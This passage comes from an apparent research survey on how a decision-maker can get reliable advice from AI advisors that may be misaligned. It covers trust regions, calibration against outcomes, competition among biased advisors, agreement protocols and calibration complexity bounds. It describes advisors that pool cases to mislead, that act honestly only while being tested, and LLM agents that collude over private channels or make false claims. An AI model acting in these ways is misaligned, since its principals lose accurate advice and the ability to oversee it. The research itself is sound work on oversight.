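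The lie would even help her if she also learned what happened to the untreated patients. The tally method would then reverse the two forecasts, and she would treat exactly the right 40 people in any similar population. A misaligned advisor that expected her to check outcomes would do better to pool cases, as the umbrella seller's advisor did.

Calibration requires many comparable cases whose outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful, but no opinion about the advisor's motives. Limits on influence work for a single decision, but the principal has to supply a probability that the advisor is honest. To use a trust region, she also has to know how often an honest advisor would make extreme reports, since this determines how suspicious an extreme report is. A hospital could start with limits and move to recalibrated forecasts as its record grows. Neither model covers this transition, and Fudenberg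 and Liang leave learning from outcomes to future work.

### Where the probability comes from

The most obvious weakness of both models is that they take $\pi$ as given. A doctor can estimate how often a blood test fails because laboratories have run it thousands of times. Nobody has a comparable count of AI systems that turned out to be honest or misaligned, and a new system may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter.

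How much an error in the estimate of $\pi$ matters depends on the decision. The doctor who limits reports to the range 0.24–0.76 has chosen the best range for $\pi = 0.9$, but she still does better than by ignoring the AI as long as the true $\pi$ is above about 0.73. If she believed every report, $\pi$ would have to be above about 0.86. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough for her. For the principal with two actions and a threshold of 0.6, however, even a small error can lead her to choose the wrong policy.

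Tests might supply some evidence. Fudenberg and Liang describe work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen on an AI that cannot tell tests from real tasks and does not fully remember earlier tasks. With enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals itself or behaves well to avoid detection. Incentives could also give the advisor a reason to be honest. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study incentives for AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown, using the fact that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

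### The cost of assuming the worst

A misaligned advisor will rarely want to minimise the principal's payoff. An AI trained to increase a laboratory's revenue would exaggerate the risk of disease but have no reason to understate it. A doctor who knew this could take low reports at face value and limit only the high ones. The trust region limits both, so she loses useful information about healthy patients. Dworczak and Smolin answer that their principal assumes the worst because she cannot rule out any particular way the advisor might go wrong, not because she believes it wants to hurt her.

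When the X-ray system is in fact honest, the accuracy the doctor loses through this caution depends heavily on $\pi$. She loses 0.9 percentage points if she had put $\pi$ at 0.9, and 3.1 points if she had put it at 0.75. At one half or below, she loses all 8.3 points that honest advice could have added. The loss is therefore small when a principal is fairly confident in her advisor and largest when she has little idea what to think of it.

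*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) weighs the expected benefits and harms of delegation instead of preparing for the worst case. It finds that delegating every decision requires almost perfect alignment, but that delegating a particular kind of decision can be worthwhile even when the AI's values differ considerably from the principal's. The laboratory's AI might be a poor judge of who needs more tests but a good judge of which tests to run first. To use this approach, however, the doctor needs a rough idea of the AI's values and how they affect her decision, whereas a trust region requires only a single probability.

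## Using several advisors with different biases

A second advisor with different interests might have shown the umbrella seller what her own advisor was holding back. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that several misaligned advisors can together serve a principal almost as well as a perfectly aligned advisor would, if their biases cancel out.

### Two drug makers

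The motivating case is a doctor who consults AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Suppose each patient does well on only one of two drugs, A or B. Of every 100 patients, 60 need A and 40 need B, but the doctor can't tell which drug a given patient needs. She earns 1 for each patient who gets the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each drug's maker runs an advisor that can tell which drug a patient needs. An advisor also earns 1 when a patient gets the right drug, plus a bonus of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its maker's drug.

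Each advisor gets a payoff of 2 when its own drug is prescribed to the wrong patient, but only 1 when the patient does well on the rival's drug. If the doctor consults only A's advisor, it tells her nothing, because without advice she prescribes A to everyone. If she consults only B's advisor, it uses the prosecutor's strategy and recommends B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 who do not. In both cases she gets 60 patients right, the same as with no advice. Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study a related problem in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, where the principal guesses the answers to many yes-or-no questions and a single advisor wants her to guess "yes". When the advisor uses its best strategy, her payoff is at most one and a half times what she would get without advice, and she gains nothing if the questions are independent.

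Now suppose the doctor compares what the two advisors offer and picks the one that would get more patients right. The payoffs per 100 patients are:

| | Patients right | A's advisor | B's advisor | Both advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 60 | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| 80 patients get B | 60 | 100 | 220 | 320 |
| Honest advice | 100 | 220 | 180 | 400 |

If everyone gets A, B's advisor can raise its payoff from 60 to 180 by offering honest advice, because the doctor will then choose that advice. If 80 patients get B, A's advisor can raise its payoff from 100 to 220 in the same way. No other dishonest arrangement is stable either. The doctor always writes 100 prescriptions, so the bonuses total 200, and the advisors' joint payoff is 200 plus twice the number of patients the doctor gets right. Whenever the doctor gets fewer than 100 right, honesty would raise the joint payoff, so at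 least one advisor gains by switching to honest advice.

### The condition and the theorems

In general, the principal's utility $u$ has to lie close to a weighted combination of the advisors' utilities $U_1, \dots, U_k$. There must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action $a$ and outcome $y$

$$\Bigl|\, \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, U_i(a, y) + c - u(a, y) \Bigr| \le \varepsilon .$$

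In the drug example, the plain average of the two advisors' utilities is the doctor's utility plus 1, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon = 0$. The biases need not be equally strong. If A's advisor had a bonus of 5 and B's had a bonus of 1, weights of 1/6 and 5/6 would cancel the biases. The principal does not need to know the weights, which appear only in the proofs.

Collina and colleagues model the interaction as a game.

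1. Each advisor commits to a rule for what it will say at every point of a conversation, given what it has observed. For an AI company, this means training a model and deploying it.
2. The principal sees the rules and decides how to use the advisors.
3. A case arrives, she talks to one or more advisors, and she acts. Every advisor's payoff depends on her action, even if she did not consult it.

An equilibrium is a set of rules from which no advisor can gain by changing its own rule alone.

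The simplest theorem concerns a principal who tries out all the advisors, then uses only the one with the highest expected payoff for her. In every equilibrium, she earns at least what a perfectly aligned advisor with the same information would give her, minus $2\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose she earned less. Any advisor could then get her to choose it by adopting the aligned advisor's rule. In equilibrium, no advisor gains from this switch, so the weighted sum of their payoffs would not rise either. But that sum is within $\varepsilon$ of her own payoff both before and after the switch, so her payoff could rise by at most $2\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption.

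A second theorem gives the same guarantee to a principal who talks to all the advisors before each decision, but it needs a further assumption. The proof adds up what each advisor would gain by turning honest, which works only if her decisions would be the same whichever advisor turned honest. This holds when one honest advisor can tell her enough to identify the best action. If an honest advisor can tell her only part of what she needs, her decision may also depend on what the others say. The third theorem covers that case, using earlier work on how two parties can combine what they know.

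### Exchanging forecasts until they agree

A doctor who has examined a patient knows things that the AI advisor does not, and the calibration guarantees don't cover that knowledge. One way to use it is an agreement protocol, in which the doctor and the advisor take turns stating their estimates, each revising in response to the other, until the estimates nearly match.

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, their current estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge between them. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two such people can come within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability $1 - \delta$ by exchanging on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ messages, however complicated their information is.

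Neither a doctor nor an AI system can do the full Bayesian calculation for a real patient. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace it with a condition called conversation calibration, which anyone can check from a record of conversations and outcomes. For example, among all the cases in which the AI said 40% in one round and the doctor answered 20% in the next, the outcome must have occurred 20% of the time. The doctor's answers must match the outcomes in this way for every other pair of numbers and in every round, and the AI's replies to her must pass the same test.

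Agreement then follows from a short argument.

1. Where the AI said 40% and the doctor said 20%, the true rate is 20%. Her reply therefore has a lower average squared error than the AI's estimate, by exactly $(0.4 - 0.2)^2 = 0.04$.
2. In the same way, any reply that differs from the previous estimate by more than $\varepsilon$ lowers the average squared error on those cases by more than $\varepsilon^2$.
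3. If more than a share $\delta$ of all conversations are still in disagreement after each of $K$ rounds, the overall average has fallen by more than $K\varepsilon^2\delta$. It was at most 1 to begin with and cannot drop below 0, so $K$ must be less than $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$.

For agreement to within 0.1 in 90% of cases, the limit is 1,000 rounds. If each forecast contains $d$ numbers, the limit is $d$ times higher. If the two parties exchange only the actions they recommend, the limit falls to $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds, and does not depend on $d$. It is lower because each disagreement raises the expected payoff by more than $\varepsilon$, instead of lowering an error by $\varepsilon^2$. These are worst-case limits, but even 100 rounds would be too many for a doctor.

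The forecast the doctor and the advisor settle on is at least as accurate, on average, as the one either of them started with. The proof uses only the record, so this guarantee holds whatever the advisor's goals, as long as its replies pass the test. But the two can agree without having pooled what they know. Collina and colleagues give the example of two people who each see one coin flip and must forecast whether the coins differ. Both say 50% and agree at once, although together they know the answer. To rule this out, one has to assume, roughly, that whenever the combined information can improve on a constant forecast, one party's own information can too. The protocol also assumes good faith. A misaligned advisor could keep its private information out of every reply and adopt the doctor's view.

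The third competition theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives a reason for good faith. The principal commits to reporting her estimates truthfully and to choosing her action at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda \times \text{estimated payoff}}$, so that small differences in what the advisors tell her only slightly change how likely she is to take each action. With $m$ actions, the randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most $(\ln m)/\lambda$. If her information and the advisors' largely overlap, in the sense that each adds less once she has the other, she does almost as well in equilibrium as if she had all of it. But the bounds are extremely loose. With two actions, guaranteeing that her estimates are within 0.1 of the truth in 90% of cases requires about 60 trillion rounds of conversation. The theorem shows that competition can work with imperfect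 communication, but it guarantees little for conversations of a realistic length.

### Testing the condition on language models

One reason to expect the condition to hold is that companies may be trying to build aligned advisors but making different errors. If the advisors' utilities are independent and each equals the principal's on average, the error in their average tends to shrink as advisors are added. For two actions and two outcomes, 254 advisors are enough to satisfy the condition at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ with 95% probability. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number needed, while adding actions and outcomes raises it only slowly.

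Collina and colleagues tested how much combining advisors helps. They asked a language model to play an ordinary person with common sense and score 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and they treated its scores as the principal's utility. To create the advisors, they had another model rephrase the same instructions in 100 ways and collected scores under each version. They repeated this with films from the MovieLens dataset, using real viewers' average ratings as the principal's utility. Then they looked for the weighted combination of advisors that came closest to the principal's utility and measured its error on items left out of the fitting.

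With all 100 advisors, the best combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single advisor on ETHICS and 75% lower on MovieLens. It gave weight to only about 18 advisors on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A plain average did much worse, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single advisor. The results were similar when the advisors played distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. In a third test, the researchers compared nine language models with real people's answers to four Pew Research Center opinion surveys, using 50 people from each. Weighted combinations again came closer to a person's answers than the best single model.

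These tests support the idea that a mixture of models can match a person better than any single model in it. They are weaker evidence for the condition itself, which limits the error for every action and outcome, not just on average. None of the models had anything to gain from the principal's choices, and on ETHICS the "person" was the same model as the advisors, given different instructions.

The researchers also computed equilibria for three small games with up to six advisors. In one of them, the principal wanted films with high ratings overall, and each advisor wanted what the fans of one genre liked. Even in the worst equilibrium, her payoff was never below the theorem's bound and was usually above it. In most cases, adding just a second advisor helped her a good deal. The advisors were tables of payoffs, not language models, and a program worked out their best strategies, so the results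 are not evidence of whether real companies or AI systems would find those strategies.

### Biases that all the advisors share

Competition cannot remove a bias that every advisor has, however many advisors there are. Suppose there is only one drug, and 30 of every 100 patients need it. The doctor earns 1 for treating a patient who needs it and loses 1 for treating one who does not. Two advisors each earn what she earns, plus 2 for every patient she treats. Like the prosecutor, they do best by recommending the drug for 60 patients, half of whom need it. She then breaks even and each advisor earns 120. If both advised her honestly, she would earn 30 but each advisor would earn only 90, so neither has a reason to do so.

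Adding an insurer's advisor could satisfy the condition. Suppose it earns what the doctor earns, plus 2 for every patient she does not treat. It gets 80 when she treats 60 patients and would get 170 by giving her honest advice. With a weight of 1/2 on the insurer's advisor and 1/4 on each of the others, the condition holds exactly. For a principal choosing advisors, having at least one with an opposing bias therefore matters more than the number of advisors.

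Advisors may also share mistakes. The theorems guarantee her only what an aligned advisor with the same information could provide, so if all the advisors believe something false, she will too. In one dataset from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can appear to agree too much simply because some questions are harder than others, which may explain some of this agreement.

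Spiro (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate how much the models have in common, because Spiro measured each error against the final yes or no. Two forecasters who both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin would have identical errors even though neither made a mistake. But all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so any weighted average of their forecasts would too. The principal would have to correct this bias herself by recalibrating the forecasts against outcomes.

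### Whether the advisors really compete

The guarantee also depends on the advisors responding to each other. If each drug maker's advisor acts as though it were the doctor's only source, A's advisor gives no information and B's advisor recommends B for 80 patients. The doctor then makes the right choice for 60 patients, even if she combines everything the advisors tell her. Collina and colleagues prove the same point using a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose utilities add up to the judge's. Asking several AI systems the same question is therefore no substitute for competition in which each company expects a rival to reveal what its own system leaves out.

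Collusion is a limited threat as long as the advisors care only about the principal's decisions. In the drug example, every dishonest arrangement lowers their joint payoff, so at least one of them would do better under honesty and has no reason to join. Payments between the advisors can give both a reason to collude. Suppose again that A's advisor has a bonus of 5 and B's a bonus of 1. When a patient who needs B gets B, A's advisor earns 1 and B's earns 2. If both keep quiet and the patient gets A, A's advisor earns 5 and B's earns 0. A's maker could then pay B's maker 3 for its silence, and both would be better off than under honesty. The utilities still satisfy the condition, but the theorems do not account for such deals, which could also be favours exchanged over many decisions.

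Experiments suggest that language models may cooperate when they are supposed to compete. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents in a competitive game colluded once they had a private channel. Competition also doesn't make agents honest with each other. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classed 12.6% of 2,583 emails between competing AI traders as misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims. However, those emails went to rivals, not to a principal who could switch to another advisor.

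*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses another difficulty, which arises when advisors serve many principals. If each advisor can offer each principal a separate version of its model, a similar guarantee holds for every principal, and only some of the advisors have to meet the condition. If each advisor must offer one public version, they may all reveal nothing. For example, two advisors might serve two hospitals. The first advisor gains a little when hospital 1 makes the right decision and a lot when hospital 2 sticks to its default, and the second advisor's interests are the reverse. Both hospitals see whatever a public model reveals, so each advisor prefers to reveal nothing.

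The same paper drops the assumption that all the advisors have the same information, but its guarantee then covers only the information they have in common. If only one advisor has seen the patient's scan, the others cannot threaten to reveal what it shows, so competition may not lead that advisor to disclose it.

### Commitment and evaluation

All of these theorems assume that an advisor cannot change its rule after the principal has seen it. This is reasonable for a model with fixed weights, since training a new one is slow and expensive, but less so for a service that its provider updates every few weeks or an agent that remembers past conversations and adapts. B's advisor could gain the doctor's trust with honest advice and then start recommending B for 80 patients. If she keeps a record, she will soon notice that half of the patients who get B do badly, so she still needs to check the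 forecasts against outcomes after she has chosen.

She also has to know how good each advisor is before she chooses. She can estimate this by testing them on the same cases, but an advisor that detects the trial can behave honestly only until it ends.

Finally, the theorems describe equilibria, which the advisors may never reach. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that, with several advisors, even finding one advisor's best reply to the others is computationally hard in general. A principal with a record of outcomes can get some benefit from several advisors without assuming an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues describe an extension of recalibration that makes her final forecasts at least as accurate as those of every advisor she consults, and it requires one extra test per advisor. The method uses whatever the advisors reveal but gives them no reason to reveal more.

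## How the cost grows with the number of outcomes and actions

A principal who wants to check or correct forecasts needs enough past cases for her averages to be reliable, and how many depends heavily on the guarantee she wants. If she has two actions and only needs the forecasts to be unbiased on the cases where she takes each one, a few thousand cases may be enough, even if each forecast is a list of 1,000 numbers. If she wants full calibration, the standard method needs billions of cases for forecasts that are lists of ten numbers.

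Most of the results below are for the online setting. The principal, or someone working for her, would run the algorithms, possibly with the advisor's forecasts as an input. The results are growth rates, so the worked figures leave out constant factors and, unless noted, logarithms.

### The classical rate for full calibration

Foster and Vohra's method restricts forecasts to a grid. If each of the $d$ numbers in a forecast can take $m$ values, the grid has $m^d$ points. The method has two sources of error.

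1. Rounding to the grid costs about $1/m$ per round, or $T/m$ in total.
2. If the forecasts are spread evenly, each grid point gets $T/m^d$ rounds. Chance variation in the outcomes produces a gap of about $\sqrt{T/m^d}$ at each point, which adds up to $\sqrt{T m^d}$ over the whole grid.

A finer grid reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two errors are equal when $m = T^{1/(d+2)}$, which gives a total calibration error of about $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$. Rivkin and colleagues give the same rate for Foster and Vohra's algorithm.

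For a yes-or-no outcome, $d = 1$ and the total error is $T^{2/3}$. An error of 0.1 per round then takes about 1,000 rounds, as in Hart's proof. With ten numbers in each forecast, a grid with steps of 0.1 has $(1/0.1)^{10}$ points, or ten billion, so the forecaster would need ten billion rounds just to use each forecast once. A group of hospitals with 1,000 patients a day would take 27,000 years to reach that many rounds. The full formula gives a trillion rounds for an error of 0.1, and halving the error multiplies that by about 4,000.

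### Yes-or-no outcomes

No forecaster can get the total error below about $\sqrt{T}$, because the number of heads in $T$ tosses of a fair coin typically differs from $T/2$ by about that much. For two decades, nobody improved on this lower bound or on the upper bound of $T^{2/3}$. In 2021 Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant raised the lower bound to $T^{0.528}$. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised it further to $T^{0.54389}$ and made the first improvement to the upper bound.

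Both advances come from a game on a row of cells, each representing a small range of forecast values. A plus sign in a cell means the event has happened more often than forecast there, and a minus sign means it has happened less often. In each round, one player points to an empty cell and the other fills it with a plus or a minus. Before filling it, the second player may erase any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to its right. The first player tries to maximize the number of signs on the board, and the second tries to minimize it.

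The erasing rule lets a forecaster offset old errors with new ones. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days with a forecast of 60%. If the chance of rain today is 50%, the forecaster can say 60% again. Today's forecast is too high, which cancels part of the earlier shortfall. So even a forecaster on the principal's side may announce a number it knows is wrong to improve its calibration record.

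Dagan and colleagues show that the second player can always remove enough signs to bring the calibration error slightly below $T^{2/3}$, but they do not say by how much. Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit bound, $T^{0.66294}$. Both proofs use a minimax argument that does not yield a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

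For a million rounds, the old upper bound on the error is 10,000, the new one is about 9,500, and the lower bound is about 1,800. The improvement therefore makes little difference to how many cases a principal needs. She gains more by changing the test to smooth calibration, which treats neighbouring forecast values as related and has an achievable error of about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000 in this example. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can improve on this rate.

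### Many possible outcomes

Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, found the first algorithm for which the number of days needed does not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. For $d$ possible outcomes and an error of $\varepsilon$ per day, this number grows as $d$ raised to a power of roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The algorithm keeps about $(\ln d)/\varepsilon^2$ simple forecasters, each of which reports how often each outcome has occurred over a recent interval. One uses the whole period, and the others use shorter and shorter intervals. Each day the algorithm picks one forecaster at random and announces its forecast.

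The proof uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. If past frequencies over a long interval predict the next outcomes poorly, the outcomes must differ between parts of that interval. Each part is then more predictable than the whole, so its entropy is lower. Entropy lies between 0 and $\ln d$, so it cannot drop by much at every time scale. With $L$ forecasters, the average error is therefore about $\sqrt{(\ln d)/L}$.

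In Peng's construction, each interval has $1/\varepsilon^4$ parts, and each part becomes an interval for the next forecaster. With 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.5, the construction takes about $10^{33}$ days, compared with $10^{301}$ for the grid method. With ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, it takes more than $10^{900}$ days, far more than the grid method's ten billion. The result settles how the number of days needed grows with $d$, but full calibration remains impractical.

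Every method, not just this algorithm, needs many more days to reach a smaller error. Peng proves that the number of days is at least about $d^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, prove that if there are enough outcomes, the number of days must grow exponentially in a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Their proof uses Foster and Vohra's theorem. If calibration took fewer days, a principal could use it to reach low swap regret faster than a known lower bound allows.

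The number of rounds also depends on how error is measured. The bounds above are for the sum of the errors in all the entries of a forecast. Fishelson and colleagues show that nearly the same algorithm works for other measures of distance. For forecasts in a ball of fixed size, with error measured as straight-line distance, the number of rounds does not depend on $d$. But this measure is more lenient. An error of 0.01 in each of 100 entries adds up to 1, while the straight-line distance is only 0.1.

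### What the hardness result rules out

*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) studies a version of the test called weak calibration. In this version, a forecast between grid points counts partly towards each neighbouring point, so a small change in the forecast changes the score only slightly. A forecaster can therefore pass without randomising.

A fast algorithm for precise weak calibration would provably also give a fast way to find an approximate Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, where neither player can gain much if only that player changes strategy.

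1. The algorithm forecasts the moves of both players in a game.
2. Each player's actual move comes from a slightly smoothed best response to the forecast of the other player's move.
3. If the forecasts are calibrated, a typical forecast must roughly match the moves it leads to. Each player is then nearly best-responding to the other, which is an approximate equilibrium.

Computer scientists widely believe that no fast algorithm can find such equilibria in every game. If they are right, no deterministic forecaster can achieve weak calibration in total time polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

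The result does not rule out a fast algorithm for randomised forecasters that pass the ordinary calibration test, or for a fixed, loose tolerance. Peng's randomised algorithm needs only about $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps of computation a day. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) traces the difference to how a forecaster chooses its forecasts. Some kinds of calibration require the forecaster to find a fixed point, which is as hard as finding an equilibrium, while others only require solving a minimax problem, which computers can do quickly.

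Hazan and Kakade left open how many rounds calibration needs, however much computing power is available. Peng answered this for high precision by proving a lower bound. For example, if the error must shrink in proportion to $1/d$, the number of rounds grows faster than any power of $d$.

### One principal with a known decision

None of this stops a principal who needs protection only for her own decision. Conditional bias on her best-response regions limits her swap regret, and she has only $k$ regions, one for each action. The algorithm of Noarov and colleagues, in the form that Rivkin and colleagues use, keeps the total bias over all the regions to about

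$$\sqrt{k\,T \ln(d k T)} .$$

The outcome dimension appears only inside the logarithm. With two actions, the bias falls to 0.1 per round after about 2,100 rounds if each forecast has ten numbers, and after about 3,100 rounds if it has 1,000. The running time is polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $T$.

This guarantee alone does not ensure that her corrected forecasts make good use of what the advisor knows. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) gives a suitable condition, which is that the forecasts must be unbiased on every combination of the action she takes and the action some benchmark rule recommends. If the benchmark rule is "best-respond to the advisor's original forecast", she does nearly as well as she would by following the advisor, and still has low swap regret. With two actions there are four combinations instead of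 two regions, which raises the number of rounds required from about 2,100 to about 4,900.

### Serving every principal at once

A public forecaster does not know its users' decisions, so it must keep its bias low on every region that any user might have. Hu and Wu (2024) solved this problem for yes-or-no outcomes in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, soon after Roth and Shi's first results. Rivkin and colleagues improved the rates for longer forecasts.

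The table omits logarithmic factors and, when the dimension is fixed, constants that depend on the dimension. For Roth and Shi's results in more than two dimensions, it shows only the growth with $T$.

| Source | Dimension $d$ | Total swap regret | Running time | Assumptions about the principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Shi | 1 | $k\sqrt{T}$ | Polynomial in $T$ | Best-responds |
| Hu and Wu | 1 | $\sqrt{T}$ | Polynomial in $T$ | Best-responds |
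| Roth and Shi | 2 | $kT^{5/8}$ | Exponential in a power of $T$ | Best-responds |
| Rivkin and colleagues | 2 | $\sqrt{kT}$ | Polynomial in $T$ | Best-responds |
| Rivkin and colleagues | Any fixed $d$ | $k^{\lceil d/2\rceil/2}\sqrt{T}$ | Polynomial in $T$ for each $d$ | Best-responds |
| Roth and Shi | Above 2 | $T^{2/3}$ | Exponential in $d$ | Responds smoothly; has at most $k$ actions, with $k$ known |
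| Roth and Shi | Above 2 | $\sqrt{T}$ | Exponential in $d$ | Best-responds to a rounded version of her utilities; $k$ known |
| Rivkin and colleagues | Any | $d\sqrt{kT}$ | Exponential in $k$ and $d$ | Best-responds; $k$ known |

A principal who responds smoothly, like the one in the third competition theorem, chooses at random but is more likely to pick actions with higher expected utility. Economists often use this model to describe people who make small mistakes.

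For comparison, a principal who knows her own utilities and runs Blum and Mansour's algorithm has swap regret of about $\sqrt{kT}$, and no algorithm can do better in general. In two dimensions, a public forecast can therefore give every user about as little swap regret as she could achieve on her own. With four actions and a million rounds, the regret bound is 2,000, down from about 22,000 under Roth and Shi's method.

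The regret bounds are smaller when the goal is only low external regret for every principal. Kleinberg and colleagues achieve about $\sqrt{T}$ for yes-or-no outcomes, and later work achieves $\sqrt{dT}$ for longer forecasts. Neither bound depends on the number of actions, but the bound for longer forecasts applies to each principal's expected regret, not to the expected value of the largest regret among them.

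### Cutting the regions into triangles

The improvement in two dimensions comes from the shape of the best-response regions. Action $a$ is the best response wherever $u(a,p) \ge u(b,p)$ for every other action $b$. Utilities are affine, so each of these comparisons cuts the space of forecasts along a flat boundary. The region for $a$ is what remains after at most $k - 1$ cuts, so it is a polytope, a shape with flat sides.

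For example, suppose a patient has disease A, disease B or neither, and the forecast gives the probabilities of A and B. A doctor can treat for A, treat for B or do nothing, and she earns 1 if her choice fits the patient's condition. The possible forecasts form a triangle, which splits into three four-sided regions, one for each choice, where that choice is best. The regions meet where all three conditions have a probability of one third. Cutting each region along a diagonal gives six triangles in total.

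Roth and Shi keep the bias low on every convex set of grid points, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Rivkin and colleagues keep it low only on triangles, which are far fewer. The forecaster does not need to know any principal's regions, because triangles from its list can always be combined to form them. For $k$ actions, the number of triangles needed is only proportional to $k$, because the regions form a flat map, and a flat map of $k$ regions has at most about $3k$ borders.

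In more dimensions, the building blocks are simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. The number needed can grow as $k^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$, where $k$ is the number of actions and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With ten actions, this expression equals 10 in two dimensions and 100,000 in ten. The proven upper bound on running time is polynomial in $T^{d^3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds in two dimensions, $T^{d^3}$ is already $10^{24}$, so the polynomial bound does not show that the algorithm is practical.

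For high dimensions, Rivkin and colleagues instead consider every way that a principal with $k$ actions could divide the whole grid into regions. They describe each utility function by $k(d+1)$ numbers, which can produce about $T^{kd^2}$ different divisions. Regret grows only with the square root of the logarithm of this count, so the bound is as low as $d\sqrt{kT}$. But the algorithm has to go through every division, and with three actions, three dimensions and 1,000 rounds, there are about $10^{81}$ of them.

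### Why the number of actions matters

Hu and Wu's bound does not depend on the number of actions. Suppose a forecaster spreads 10,000 yes-or-no forecasts evenly over 100 values. Each value gets 100 cases, so its observed rate typically differs from the forecast by about 0.05 through chance alone, and the calibration error per case is about that size. A principal with a threshold of 1/2 loses only when the forecast and the observed rate fall on opposite sides of 1/2. This can usually happen only for forecasts within about 0.05 of 1/2, which make up a tenth of the cases, so her average loss is about a tenth of the calibration error. A principal with more actions has more thresholds, but because her payoffs are bounded, her total loss is still of the same order as the loss at a single threshold.

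This reasoning does not carry over to longer forecasts, because decisions no longer break down into thresholds on a single number. Rivkin and colleagues construct a principal who has a separate action $a_v$ for every forecast $v$ in the record and for every corrected forecast she might substitute. Her utility is

$$u(a_v, y) = \langle v, y\rangle - \tfrac12\|v\|^2 + \tfrac12 ,$$

which makes $a_v$ the best response to the forecast $v$. For her, swapping actions amounts to correcting forecasts, and her swap regret is exactly half of the total squared calibration error.

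A forecaster that guaranteed every principal swap regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, however many actions she had, would therefore achieve an ordinary calibration error of about $T^{3/4}$ in any fixed dimension. This would be a major advance, since the best known rate in ten dimensions is $T^{11/12}$. The lower bounds on calibration do not rule out such a forecaster, because they allow the constant to grow quickly with $d$. For a principal with a few actions, the dependence on $k$ matters little, since going from one action to four only doubles the $\sqrt{kT}$ bound.

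### Utilities that are not linear in the forecast

The dam operator's utility became linear once the forecast gave a probability for each band of rainfall. Lu and colleagues generalise this by choosing simple functions of the outcome whose weighted sums can closely approximate any utility in a given family. The forecaster predicts the average of each simple function, and the operator's utility is then nearly linear in this longer forecast.

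For one river, the added length is modest, and the amount of data needed is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Earlier methods for outcomes on a continuous scale needed exponentially more data as the error shrank. But if damage depends on the rainfall in each of ten valleys, and rainfall is divided into ten bands, there are ten billion combinations. In general, the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

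The cost grows more slowly for some kinds of utility. It is polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for utilities with constant elasticity of substitution, a standard economic model of goods that can partly replace each other. For Cobb–Douglas utilities, which multiply powers of the quantities, it is exponential only in the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. For Leontief utilities, which depend only on the scarcest item, as when a rescue team needs both a boat and a crew, it is still exponential in $d$ but polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

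### Very large action sets

Some principals choose an amount from a continuous range, such as how many doses of vaccine to order. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for choices between 0 and 1 when the losses are convex and do not change too abruptly. Its swap regret is about $\sqrt{T}$, down from $T^{2/3}$.

No fixed set of values to choose from achieves this. When demand is certain, a coarse set leaves the order too far from it, and when demand varies a lot, a fine set leaves too few cases at each value to tell which order is best. Hu and colleagues therefore use fine steps when the outcome is nearly certain and coarse steps when it is not. The same method calibrates forecasts of a median, which the principal needs if ordering one dose too many is as bad as ordering one too few. If she orders the forecast median,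 calibration means that demand exceeds her order on about half of the days with the same forecast.

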